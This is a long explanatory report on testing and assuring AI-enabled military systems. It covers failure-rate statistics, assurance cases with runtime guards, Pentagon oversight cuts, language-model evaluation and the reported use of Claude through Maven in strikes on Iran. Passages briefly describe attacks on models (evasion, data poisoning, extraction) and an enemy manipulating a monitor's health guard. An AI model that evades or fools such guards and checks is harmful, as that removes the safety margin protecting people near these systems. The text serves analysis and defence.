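The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers testing during a system's development. It says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because small changes in input can change the output and the models have so many parameters. Frequent new versions make it even harder to generalise from a test. The department recommends supplementing physical tests with mathematical proof and involving testers from the start, including when officials write the requirements.

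Involving testers early matters because a requirement determines the size of the test. "Detects tanks reliably" is too vague to test. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that a system "misses no more than 2% of tanks within three kilometres in daylight" takes 150 independent trials without a miss. Showing that it "misses no more than one in a million" takes 3 million, and a tester can point that out before anyone signs a contract.

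The Department of Defense published its guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025. It covers methods including adversarial testing, automated searches for outliers and boundaries, and tests on surrogate platforms. It warns that when a machine acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. A test flight with nobody aboard has no pilot to take over, so the test team has to provide that protection in other ways.

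Testers can also accept more risk when no one is aboard the aircraft, provided that the people below are safe. The drone in the earlier ground-risk example could crash only twice in 10,000 hours over farmland. Over a test range with one person per square kilometre, the same tolerance permits a crash every 100 hours. A team can therefore fly an immature model there and learn from its failures. The calculation holds only while the drone stays on the range, so the team needs a way to end the flight without relying on the model.

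When an aircraft carries no crew, testers can use crashes as data. To test a limit of one crash per 1,000 hours while allowing ten failures, a team would fly about 17,000 hours. A drone with half that crash rate would crash eight or nine times during the test. No one would plan such a test with a crew aboard. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers link real equipment to simulations for the most dangerous conditions, so that they can explore failures safely.

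### How a passed test can mislead

The easiest way to inflate a test is to count near-duplicates. A camera that takes ten images a second collects 26,393 of them in 44 minutes, but they may show only a few signs in one kind of weather. A standard correction for groups of related images is:

equivalent independent images = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

*N* is the total number of images, *m* is the number in each group, and *r* is the correlation between the errors within a group. If testers collect 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches, and the errors within an approach have a correlation of 0.5, the 26,400 images are equivalent to about 4,100 independent ones.

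Near-duplicates also make a test less reliable when some are in the training data and others in the test, because the model is then tested on scenes almost identical to those it was trained on. The Pentagon's rule against shared items does not clearly prevent this, since an image taken a tenth of a second later counts as a different item. Splitting the data by flight, place and date is safer, because a whole day's footage then goes into either the training data or the test.

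Test data also need to be representative, because a large test in one condition provides almost no evidence about a condition it left out. If the sign detector completes 15,000 approaches on dry days without a miss, the test shows that it meets its limit on dry days. If 5% of real approaches take place in snow, the detector could still miss every sign in the snow, which would put its overall miss rate at 250 times the limit. Showing that it meets the limit separately in each of ten conditions takes 150,000 approaches, so programmes need to choose the conditions that matter and exclude others from the approved use.

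If a simulator omits a real-world condition, every trial can miss the failures that condition causes. Ten million simulated approaches without a miss suggest a miss rate below 3 in 10 million in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that occurs in one real approach in 1,000 and blinds the detector, the real miss rate is at least one in 1,000. The Department of Defense requires programmes to validate their simulators and to concentrate on how faithfully the simulators represent the system and its environment.

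The zero-failure rule also applies to validating the simulator. If testers repeat 300 real approaches in the simulator and the detector gives the same result every time, they can say with 95% confidence that the simulator is wrong about fewer than 1% of approaches. That limit is 50 times the detector's permitted miss rate. To show by comparison alone that the simulator leaves out no more than 2 misses in 10,000 approaches, they would need 15,000 real approaches, which is enough to test the detector without the simulator. Separate checks on the simulated camera, lighting and aircraft motion can strengthen the case, but they depend on the engineers having thought of everything that matters. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures than for showing that a very low failure rate has been met.

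Every method so far assumes that inputs arrive by chance, but an enemy can choose them. Suppose a model misidentifies one vehicle in a million because of an unusual paint pattern. Testers would need about 3 million vehicles to confirm a rate that low, and they would probably never learn about the pattern. An enemy who discovers it can paint it on every tank, and the model will then misidentify all of them. More random trials would not have helped, because the failure rate was measured under a profile of use that the enemy has changed.

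For live-fire tests, the Department of Defense requires attacks on the AI itself, including evasion (inputs designed to deceive the model), poisoning (tampering with its data) and attempts to extract information from it. The result depends on the attacker's skill, time and access to the model, so testers should report all three along with the success rate. If a team fails to fool a model in two weeks, that result is useful, but the team cannot convert it into a failure rate per use and add it to the rate from ordinary trials.

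## Arguing that the system is safe enough

Suppose the no-entry sign detector completes 15,000 approaches without a miss. That result is evidence that the detector meets its limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 only if the approaches resemble those in service, the labels are right, the training data contained none of the test footage, and the aircraft carries the same model that the testers used. Running more approaches would not settle any of these points. Engineers therefore submit an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require such cases.

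### The parts of an assurance case

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) that build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the detector misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000". Evidence is factual material, such as a test log, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. If engineers assert a claim without justifying it, it becomes an assumption.

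The claim at the top of a case, such as "the aircraft taxis safely", is usually too vague to test. Engineers make it more precise and split it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly. Each step needs a justification, called a side claim. If they split "the detector works in service" into "it works by day" and "it works at night", the side claim is that day and night cover all the approved conditions. This side claim would be false if the aircraft also taxied at dusk and nobody had tested that.

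A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Some are reasons to believe the claim is false, such as a faded sign that the detector misses every time. Others only weaken the support for it. If half the test footage turns out to come from the airport where the developers collected their training data, the detector may still meet its limit, but the test no longer shows that it does.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

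Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) so that a team can build the safety case for a learned component while developing the component. Each of its six stages produces documents and a section of the safety argument. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a car that must obey stop signs.

In stage 1, the team describes the component, the surrounding system and the place of use, and lists the safety requirements the component must meet. These requirements come from the hazard analysis of the whole car and do not mention machine learning. When a stop sign stands within 80 metres on the car's path, the detector must find it in 95% of frames. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

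Stage 2 turns this list into requirements that developers can train and test a model against. It also produces a validation report, based on expert review or simulation. In the example, the detector has to maintain a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and obstruction. This standard score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right, and how closely its boxes fit the signs.

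However, a system can pass on this score without meeting the original requirements. A detector that finds 90% of signs, boxes them perfectly and never raises a false alert has an average precision of 0.90. It would pass despite missing 10% of frames, when the limit is 5%. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that the chosen score satisfies the original requirements, so a careful reviewer should catch this. The simplest fix is to keep the 95% as a separate requirement.

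In stage 3, the team writes requirements for the data and a report justifying them. It then assembles separate datasets for development, internal testing and final verification, and records how it made them and the results of its checks. The example uses images from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also adds synthetic images because too few real images show heavy rain.

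One data requirement in the example is to have images of every viable combination of conditions. The listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage give up to 1,728 combinations. Using the zero-failure rule to check the 5% limit on misses separately for each combination would take about 60 independent images per combination, or roughly 100,000 for all 1,728.

Stage 4 produces the model, the internal test results and a development log of each design decision and the reason for it. Here the developers start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, so they have to explain in the log why what the network learned is suitable for a car.

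Stage 5 requires verification to be independent of development. The verifiers test the model on data that the developers have not used, and they report the results and justify the data. They deliberately include many hard examples, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. These are rarer on the road than in the test data, so a safety case that claims a failure rate needs a separate statistical argument.

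Stage 6 covers installing the model in the car. The team logs its assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, reports whether the actual equipment matches them, and records an integration test plan and its results. In the example, the car's computer stores the model's weights less precisely than the development computer did, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's computer.

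AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and it does not cover large language models. It produces a safety case for one component, which the team must fit into a safety case for the whole system.

### Filling in a template for a system with a monitor

One of the Adelard templates covers a learned sensor with a monitor that can override it. The monitor consists of guards and a recovery action. An environment guard detects conditions outside the approved ones, a health guard checks for signs that the model is unreliable, and a behaviour guard verifies that the system stays within permitted limits. In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues use no machine learning in the guards, because the guards need more assurance than the sensor.

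Suppose an army depot wants an uncrewed vehicle to carry supplies between its buildings at up to 3 metres per second. A learned detector looks for people in the camera images. The top claim is that, on the depot's roads in dry daylight, the vehicle hits a person no more than once in 100,000 hours.

| Part of the template | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sensor | The detector misses a person in the vehicle's path at most once in 100 hours | 300 hours of representative driving without a miss |
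| Environment guard | A light meter and a rain sensor stop the vehicle outside the approved conditions | Bench tests of both sensors |
| Health guard | Software reruns the detector on slightly altered copies of the image and slows the vehicle if the answers differ | Tests with blurred and noisy images |
| Behaviour guard | A laser scanner orders a stop when anything is within 4 metres ahead | 3,000 runs at dummies with the detector switched off, without a collision |
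| Recovery action | The brakes stop the vehicle within those 4 metres | The same runs, and separate brake tests |
| Side claim | Whatever defeats the detector does not also defeat the laser or the brakes | An analysis of shared causes |

If the vehicle takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 3.75 metres to stop. The laser and brakes together fail in at most one run in 1,000, so the calculated collision rate is:

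0.01 misses per hour × 0.001 failures per miss = 0.00001 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours

Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The calculation assumes no benefit from the health guard, which is prudent because the detector may give the same wrong answer for every altered copy of an object unlike anything in its training data.

A critic could attack the side claim by asking about a mechanic lying on the road to look under a lorry. The laser beam, mounted at knee height, would pass over the mechanic, and a detector trained mostly on people standing up might miss the mechanic too. The 3,000 runs are no answer, because all the dummies stood upright. Suppose that 2% of the people the detector misses are lying down and the laser misses every one of them. The collision rate is then:

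0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00021 per hour

That is one collision in about 4,800 hours, or 21 times the limit.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest several answers to such defeaters, including more evidence, a narrower claim, and a calculation that allows for some dependence between sensor and guard. The depot could add a second beam at ankle height and make another 3,000 runs at dummies lying down. It needs that many because the original calculation left no margin, so the new beam must also fail no more than once in 1,000 runs. The depot could instead fence off the repair area and limit the claim to roads inside the fence. If it changes nothing, an official has to accept or refuse a rate of one collision in 4,800 hours.

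The ankle-height beam creates a new doubt, because it may stop the vehicle for kerbs and litter, and a lorry behind might not stop in time. Adelard's list of defeaters for this template includes guards that react when they don't need to. The template does not cover attackers or the handover to a human operator, so a defence programme has to write those parts of the case itself. For example, an enemy who learned what triggers the health guard could use it to delay supplies.

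### What different bodies ask for

The US Navy's usual level of rigor includes code review, but Miller and Nagy, in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, call this "not practicable" for learned functions. Nagy (2022), funded by the Navy's ordnance safety authority, proposed 14 replacement tasks in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*. The tasks were developed on a trial project with two package-delivery robots.

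The tasks mostly concern data and test results. Developers set aside randomly chosen test data before training begins, estimate how often inputs will be missing in the field, and tabulate each kind of error. They also justify the use of AI instead of conventional code and its degree of autonomy. In the accompanying slides, Nagy recommends all 14 tasks for the most demanding of five levels and four for the least demanding.

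A programme could finish these tasks for a neural network, so adopting them would restore the choice between doing the work and formally accepting the risk. But three of the tasks are reviews of best practice, which are a weak substitute for checking what the code does. The proposals are Nagy's own views, not Navy policy.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) extends the assurance case beyond safety. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, argue that separate reviews can each pass a system that has a dangerous weakness. For example, a security team might check a robot's software and a safety board its mechanical parts, without either testing how the robot responds to manipulated images.

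Under this framework, a programme first writes an assurance plan with its claims, the evidence each one needs and how reviewers will judge it. It then tests and improves the system until its stakeholders accept the assurance case, and keeps the case up to date while the system is in service. The framework sets no acceptable level of performance or risk, so two programmes could follow it and accept very different failure rates.

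The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a more detailed guideline for civil aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled data and do not change once in use, and it excludes functions whose failure would be worse than "major" on aviation's severity scale. The no-entry sign detector would qualify because a faulty alert is a minor hazard, but the three-camera runway alignment system would not. Paul and colleagues developed a separate safety argument for the runway system in research for the US Department of Transportation, though this research is not FAA policy.

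The guideline is late. Its first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with the supporting document on use cases due six months later.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) feared the draft would arrive too late for the agency's own rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objected that it emphasised the development process over the model used in flight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for manufacturers, which would save money if both regulators accepted one process.

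The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the approved conditions. Applicants would then show that the deployed system meets these requirements. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask whether validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment.

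| Approach | Main evidence | Where the failure limit comes from | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Records of requirements, data, training, verification and deployment | The system's hazard analysis | Published method that has informed Dstl guidance |
| Adelard templates | Evidence for each claim, and answers to defeaters | The system's safety requirements | Published in 2021 as a basis for discussion |
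| Navy AI tasks | Justifications, data tables and error counts | The programme | One researcher's proposal |
| 2025 US defence framework | An assurance plan, assessments and an accepted case | The programme and its stakeholders | Proposal |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Records of data, training, verification and installation | The system's safety requirements | Draft |
| FAA | Measured properties of the deployed model | Requirements agreed for each project | Case by case |
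| EASA | Validation, data quality, explanations and human oversight | The aviation safety assessment | Proposed rules |

None of these approaches supplies the acceptable failure rate, so the programme still has to choose one.

### Does a case find the truth or only support?

The team that writes a case usually wants approval. It chooses the claims and the tests, and often decides when it has answered a doubt, so it can easily gather evidence for the system and overlook evidence against it. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among possible sources of doubt about a case. They also describe calculating confidence as a research topic, and say that in many situations it amounts to judging that a doubt is no longer significant.

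A safety case can be doubtful overall even when reviewers are fairly confident in each of its claims. Suppose a case rests on ten claims that must all be true, and reviewers are 90% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A reviewer who approves the claims one at a time may never notice how low the overall probability is.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that the remedy is to search deliberately for counter-evidence. One way is to write a counter-case, the best available argument that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops to find defeaters, with people from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and experts from the United States and Germany. The defeaters they found included guards that respond too slowly and a sensor and guard that both depend on the same satellite navigation signal.

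Experience with AMLAS supports both sides. A team applied it to software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, but deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The software could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue. The safety case had been incomplete, though Paterson and colleagues report that the discovery led the team to re-evaluate its hazard analysis.

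In the stop-sign example, a reader can spot the gap between a score of 0.90 and a 95% detection rate because AMLAS requires the team to write both down. A test report with only the score would not have shown the gap. But this helps only if somebody outside the team reads the case closely, so a programme should pay for a counter-case by people who do not depend on its approval.

Another objection is that completing more tasks may make a system safer, but nobody can convert the tasks into a failure rate. One of the Navy tasks is to score how well the training data match experts' ranking of the features that matter most. Nagy gives an example with a score of 8.3 out of 10 and suggests that anything above 5, or perhaps 7.5, might be reasonable. The score is useful for spotting poor data, but a model trained on data that scores 8.3 could miss one target in ten or one in 10,000.

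Some conventional measures are meaningless for neural networks. Engineers normally measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests exercise. In a neural network, every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Tests could therefore reach full coverage on a detector that misses every sign.

The published applications of AMLAS include a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis, an emergency braking system for cars and a wildfire alert. They show that teams can complete a safety case, but not that the resulting systems fail less often than others. Paterson and colleagues describe their paper as mainly conceptual and are still evaluating the method.

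Supporters of process can answer that test results depend on it, because without records of the data and the model version, nobody can tell whether 15,000 successful approaches are evidence about the detector on the aircraft. The process in ARP6983/ED-324 is also meant to limit development errors and unintended behaviour. The drafters' presentation describes a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, like other software, but also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. The FAA's emphasis on measuring the deployed model fits the second description better, since a model can meet its threshold and still make mistakes.

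In the Adelard template for a learned sensor, evidence from the development process gives the assessor some initial confidence, which trials then raise or lower. Under the conservative method of Zhao and colleagues, the sign detector needs about 11,000 fewer failure-free approaches if the assessor starts at 90% confidence instead of 50%. Good process evidence could therefore replace a lot of testing, but only if it justifies the extra confidence.

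Finding out whether it does would take a record of many learned components, showing which tasks each team completed and how often the component then failed in service. Aviation is only beginning to build such a record, since EASA expected its first formal approvals around the end of 2025. If components with the full set of tasks miss their targets as often as the rest, regulators should replace those tasks. For now, a programme has good reason to use process records to check that a test was valid, but little basis for accepting them instead of the test.

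## Deciding whether to field the system

According to the safety argument for the depot's supply vehicle, unless somebody changed the vehicle or its route, it would hit a person about once in 4,800 hours, against a limit of once in 100,000 hours. An official with the authority to accept that risk now has to decide whether the vehicle goes into service.

### What the official sees, and the four choices

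The official needs the target rate, the estimated rate with its confidence level, the conditions in which testers measured it, and a list of unresolved doubts. Rates per hour are hard to judge, so the submission should also convert them into numbers of events. Ten vehicles that each run 2,000 hours a year would hit about four people a year at the estimated rate, and one every five years at the target rate. The official should also know the risk of not fielding the vehicle, since soldiers would go on driving lorries around the depot and those lorries also hit people.

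| Decision | What it means for the supply vehicle |
|---|---|
| Accept | It runs as it is, with about four collisions a year |
| Restrict | It runs, but stays out of the repair area, where mechanics lie on the road |
| Delay | Engineers fit a laser beam at ankle height and make another 3,000 test runs |
| Refuse | Soldiers keep driving lorries |

Delaying for a test makes sense only if the result could change the decision. If the official would approve the vehicle whatever the extra runs showed, the depot may as well skip them.

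Restricting the vehicle's use keeps most of its benefit, but the restriction only works if the approval is precise. An approval "for use in suitable conditions" sets no real limit. A better one would cover one version of the detector with one set of sensors, at up to 3 metres per second, in dry daylight, outside the repair area, on no more than ten vehicles, for twelve months. It would also list the events that suspend it, such as a collision or a software change. Where possible, equipment should enforce each limit. The depot's light meter and rain sensor already stop the vehicle in poor light or rain, and a satellite-navigation boundary could keep it out of the repair area.

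An end date stops a temporary approval from becoming permanent because nobody reviewed it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) provides a precedent. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, but lets them grant exceptions for up to a year. Agency heads must report each exception in writing within 30 days. An official could attach similar terms to the approval of a system that misses its target rate.

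### The argument for moving fast

In January 2026, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). In AI research, alignment usually means that a model pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and in context it seems to cover most ways a system might not do what commanders want.

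Hegseth also told the department to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he probably meant the testing rules themselves rather than obstacles that testers face. The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not in statute. The department itself wrote many of the rules for setting failure rates, including the risk matrix and the manual on test data, so in principle the board could waive many of them.

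Officials running the strategy's priority projects report monthly on how quickly they deploy systems. Hegseth also asked for measures of usage and "mission impact", but not for a failure rate.

The strategy makes a general claim about risk, and the claim can be checked one system at a time. Fielding a system early has to bring a real gain, and the check that the department skips has to be what was holding the system up. Any flaw that the check would have found must also do less harm than the delay. In a simple model, fielding now is better than testing first when:

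(1 − q) × s × D > q × h × m

Here *q* is the chance that the system has a serious flaw that the test would find, *s* is the number of lives a sound system saves each month, and *D* is the length of the test in months. A flawed system causes *h* deaths a month for the *m* months until someone notices the flaw and withdraws the system. The figures below are invented, and *D* is 3 in every row.

| System | s | q | h | m | Expected gain from fielding now | Expected loss |
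|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine detector at the front | 2 | 10% | 4 | 1 | 5.4 lives | 0.4 lives |
| Targeting aid; errors take six months to notice | 1 | 30% | 10 | 6 | 2.1 lives | 18 lives |
| Targeting aid; errors take a week to notice | 1 | 30% | 10 | 0.25 | 2.1 lives | 0.75 lives |
| Targeting aid used only to send a second drone for a closer look | 0.5 | 30% | 0.5 | 6 | 1.05 lives | 0.9 lives |

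Hegseth's claim holds easily for the mine detector. For the targeting aid, it holds only if someone notices the errors within about three weeks. People learn of a missed mine at once, but they may count a wrongly chosen target as a success for months if nobody visits the site. Even when errors are noticed slowly, fielding the restricted aid is slightly better than waiting, which is one reason to consider restricting a system before delaying it. In peacetime, when neither system would save anyone, a three-month test does almost no harm.

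The model leaves out considerations on both sides. Hegseth described military AI as a race, and if an enemy would gain a lasting advantage from a three-month lead, delay would do much more harm than the table suggests. On the other hand, the model adds soldiers' and civilians' lives together as if they were interchangeable, and it leaves out the chance that one flaw shows up in every copy on the same day. Still, the claim seems unlikely to hold for every system, though it seems right as a default for cheap, reversible tools whose errors are obvious.

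### Does testing cause the delay?

Delay in fielding the fighters' ground collision avoidance system very probably killed people. The system worked by the early 1990s but has a record of saving pilots only since 2014. Defenders of the strategy can cite this case, but a faulty accident analysis, rather than a safety test, caused the delay, and a board that waived test requirements would not have corrected the analysis.

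GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit of the department's testing policies, found that the department had yet to reach its goal of developing weapons rapidly, and that programmes blamed some delays on problems they discovered during testing. Without the tests, those problems would still have existed, and forces would have discovered them on the battlefield.

GAO also compared the department with companies that bring complex products to market quickly. They involve testers early, test in short cycles and ask users for feedback as they go. The department's policies for its two most expensive acquisition routes largely lacked these practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the department and its services accepted seven in full and five in part. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and the Army and Navy expected some revisions to take until the end of 2027. If GAO is right,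 the department could save time by changing how it tests, without giving up the evidence that testing provides.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, take a similar position. They think the Pentagon's removal of barriers was long overdue, but that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts faster. They also argue that hurried evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it. They report that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. New projects are often late, so this is weak evidence about the strategy as a whole, but it suggests that some of the remaining obstacles were not rules.

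High usage is not enough reason to field a system either. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that fewer than half of the department's employees use AI and that the quality of the resulting work is unproven. A department that funds systems according to usage could fund a popular tool that is often wrong.

### Who is left to check

How quickly an organisation notices errors depends on the people whose job is to look for them. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) oversees both the Pentagon's adoption of AI and its responsible use. GAO reported on that work in October 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office had filled three of 10 authorised positions by February, when the department counted 378 uses of AI. Officials thought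 the true number was probably higher.

The department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, and the council still had no charter setting out its role or how often it should meet. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but officials thought they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

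According to GAO, the CDAO stopped reporting to the deputy secretary in that reorganisation and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary also runs the board that can waive testing rules, so one official oversees both the people who are supposed to raise concerns and the board that can set them aside.

GAO also asked ten military services and defence agencies about one AI use each in the summer of 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. The ten answers cannot represent 378 uses, and GAO did not claim that they did. But an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system cannot estimate how long its errors would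 go unnoticed, and in the earlier comparison that length of time was enough to reverse the decision.

Weapons get a second check from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in use, to give an independent opinion on whether a weapon works. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. DefenseScoop reported that it had 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of the congressional armed services committees instead cite GAO's count of authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30.

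The list of programmes the office oversees also shrank, from 265 to 173. On those figures, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a separate audit, found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now at greater risk of getting weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped.

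Hegseth justified the cuts with an internal review that had found redundant functions, and expected savings of more than $300 million a year. According to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials thought the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The services run the tests themselves, but with a smaller office, fewer people outside the service that wants the weapon read the results closely. GAO's evidence comes largely from staff who lost colleagues and have an interest in what GAO concludes, but they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to read.

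The loss may matter most for fast programmes. The "middle tier" of acquisition is a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, and by February 2026 only 15 of its roughly 110 efforts were on the office's list. GAO reported that staff worried the services could use this route to avoid operational testing, but it did not report this as established practice. The office's annual reports had also disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, so outsiders now have less information.

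### Models without a fixed task

Every method so far has counted failures at a single task, such as a detector missing the sign. A large language model, which writes text in reply to whatever a user types, has no single task. An intelligence officer might ask it to summarise intercepted messages and then to plan a fuel convoy.

A failure probability depends on which inputs occur and which of them the model gets wrong. For a general-purpose model, nobody knows how often each input will occur, because users keep inventing new requests. Whether an answer is wrong is also often a matter of opinion. Two experienced planners, for example, may disagree about whether a convoy plan is good. In NSPM-11, the White House defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition can't be applied to a general-purpose model until somebody specifies what the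 model is required to do and under what conditions.

A single score for such a model therefore means little. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models invented facts in 27% to 85% of answers to short factual questions, and in up to 94% of answers about things that do not exist. The benchmark dates from April 2025, and newer models may do much better. But the results varied so much by model and type of question that an officer could not have used an average to predict what to expect from a summary of intercepted messages.

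Evaluation works once somebody defines the task. Suppose the task is to summarise ten intelligence reports about a site. Testers count a failure whenever the summary contradicts the reports or omits something that would change a commander's decision. Under the zero-failure rule, if 300 independent summaries contain no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. That result applies to the same task with similar reports and instructions, and provides almost no evidence about how often the system would fail at planning a convoy.

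Testing many tasks soon requires a lot of work. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 on each of 50 tasks, testers need a total of 150,000 answers without a failure. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, checking them all takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of one person's work. Testers have to restart the count for each new version of the model, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. A second model could help check the answers, but testers would first have to measure how often it misses the same errors.

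Omissions are especially hard for users to catch. An analyst who reads in a summary that a bridge carries military traffic can check the source. If the summary leaves out a report that refugees are also using the bridge, the analyst has no reason to look for it. Testers who know what the original reports contain can count such omissions. Adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model fail, can uncover weaknesses that nobody thought of, but it doesn't show how often they will cause failures.

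An official can therefore approve a model for a list of tested tasks, with a named person checking the output against the originals, but has no sound basis for approving it for "general use". This limit hardly matters for tasks that cannot hurt anyone, such as drafting a routine letter, but it does matter when the output could affect a military strike.

The department's manual on operational testing excludes generative AI. In June 2026, the president issued NSPM-11, which ordered defence and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods for AI within 120 days, by 3 October. Kane and Chaudhry complain that NSPM-11 neither made a specific office responsible for assurance nor provided money for it. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the order assigns the test methods to named officials, but staffing the tests costs much more than writing the methods. They add that on 1 May the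 department increased the number of approved suppliers of leading models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in people to evaluate the models.

### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

The military was using a language model in combat planning by then. Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir built from the earlier Maven project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists computer-vision detection, target management and generative AI among the system's functions. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024.

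Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that the system supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry, drawing on the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But a source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that its main task was to sift through and summarise intelligence reports, and that people decided on the targets. Both accounts of Claude's role can be true, because ranking reports about possible targets affects which targets people consider first.

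It is also unclear which model did what. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that officials credited a different chatbot with a part in the campaign. These figures all count targets and strikes but don't measure accuracy, and a system can supply targets quickly even if they are wrong.

The pace does not prove that people checked carelessly. If an officer needs half an hour to check a target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, which about 63 officers working eight-hour shifts could cover in a day. A large headquarters could manage that. Whether this one did depends on how many officers checked targets and for how long. Stanley said that minimising mistakes was his biggest worry about the faster pace, and that a person always analyses the situation.

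On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them children. Klare reports that a preliminary Central Command assessment found that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. Klare also says the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Klare concludes that AI's role is unclear.

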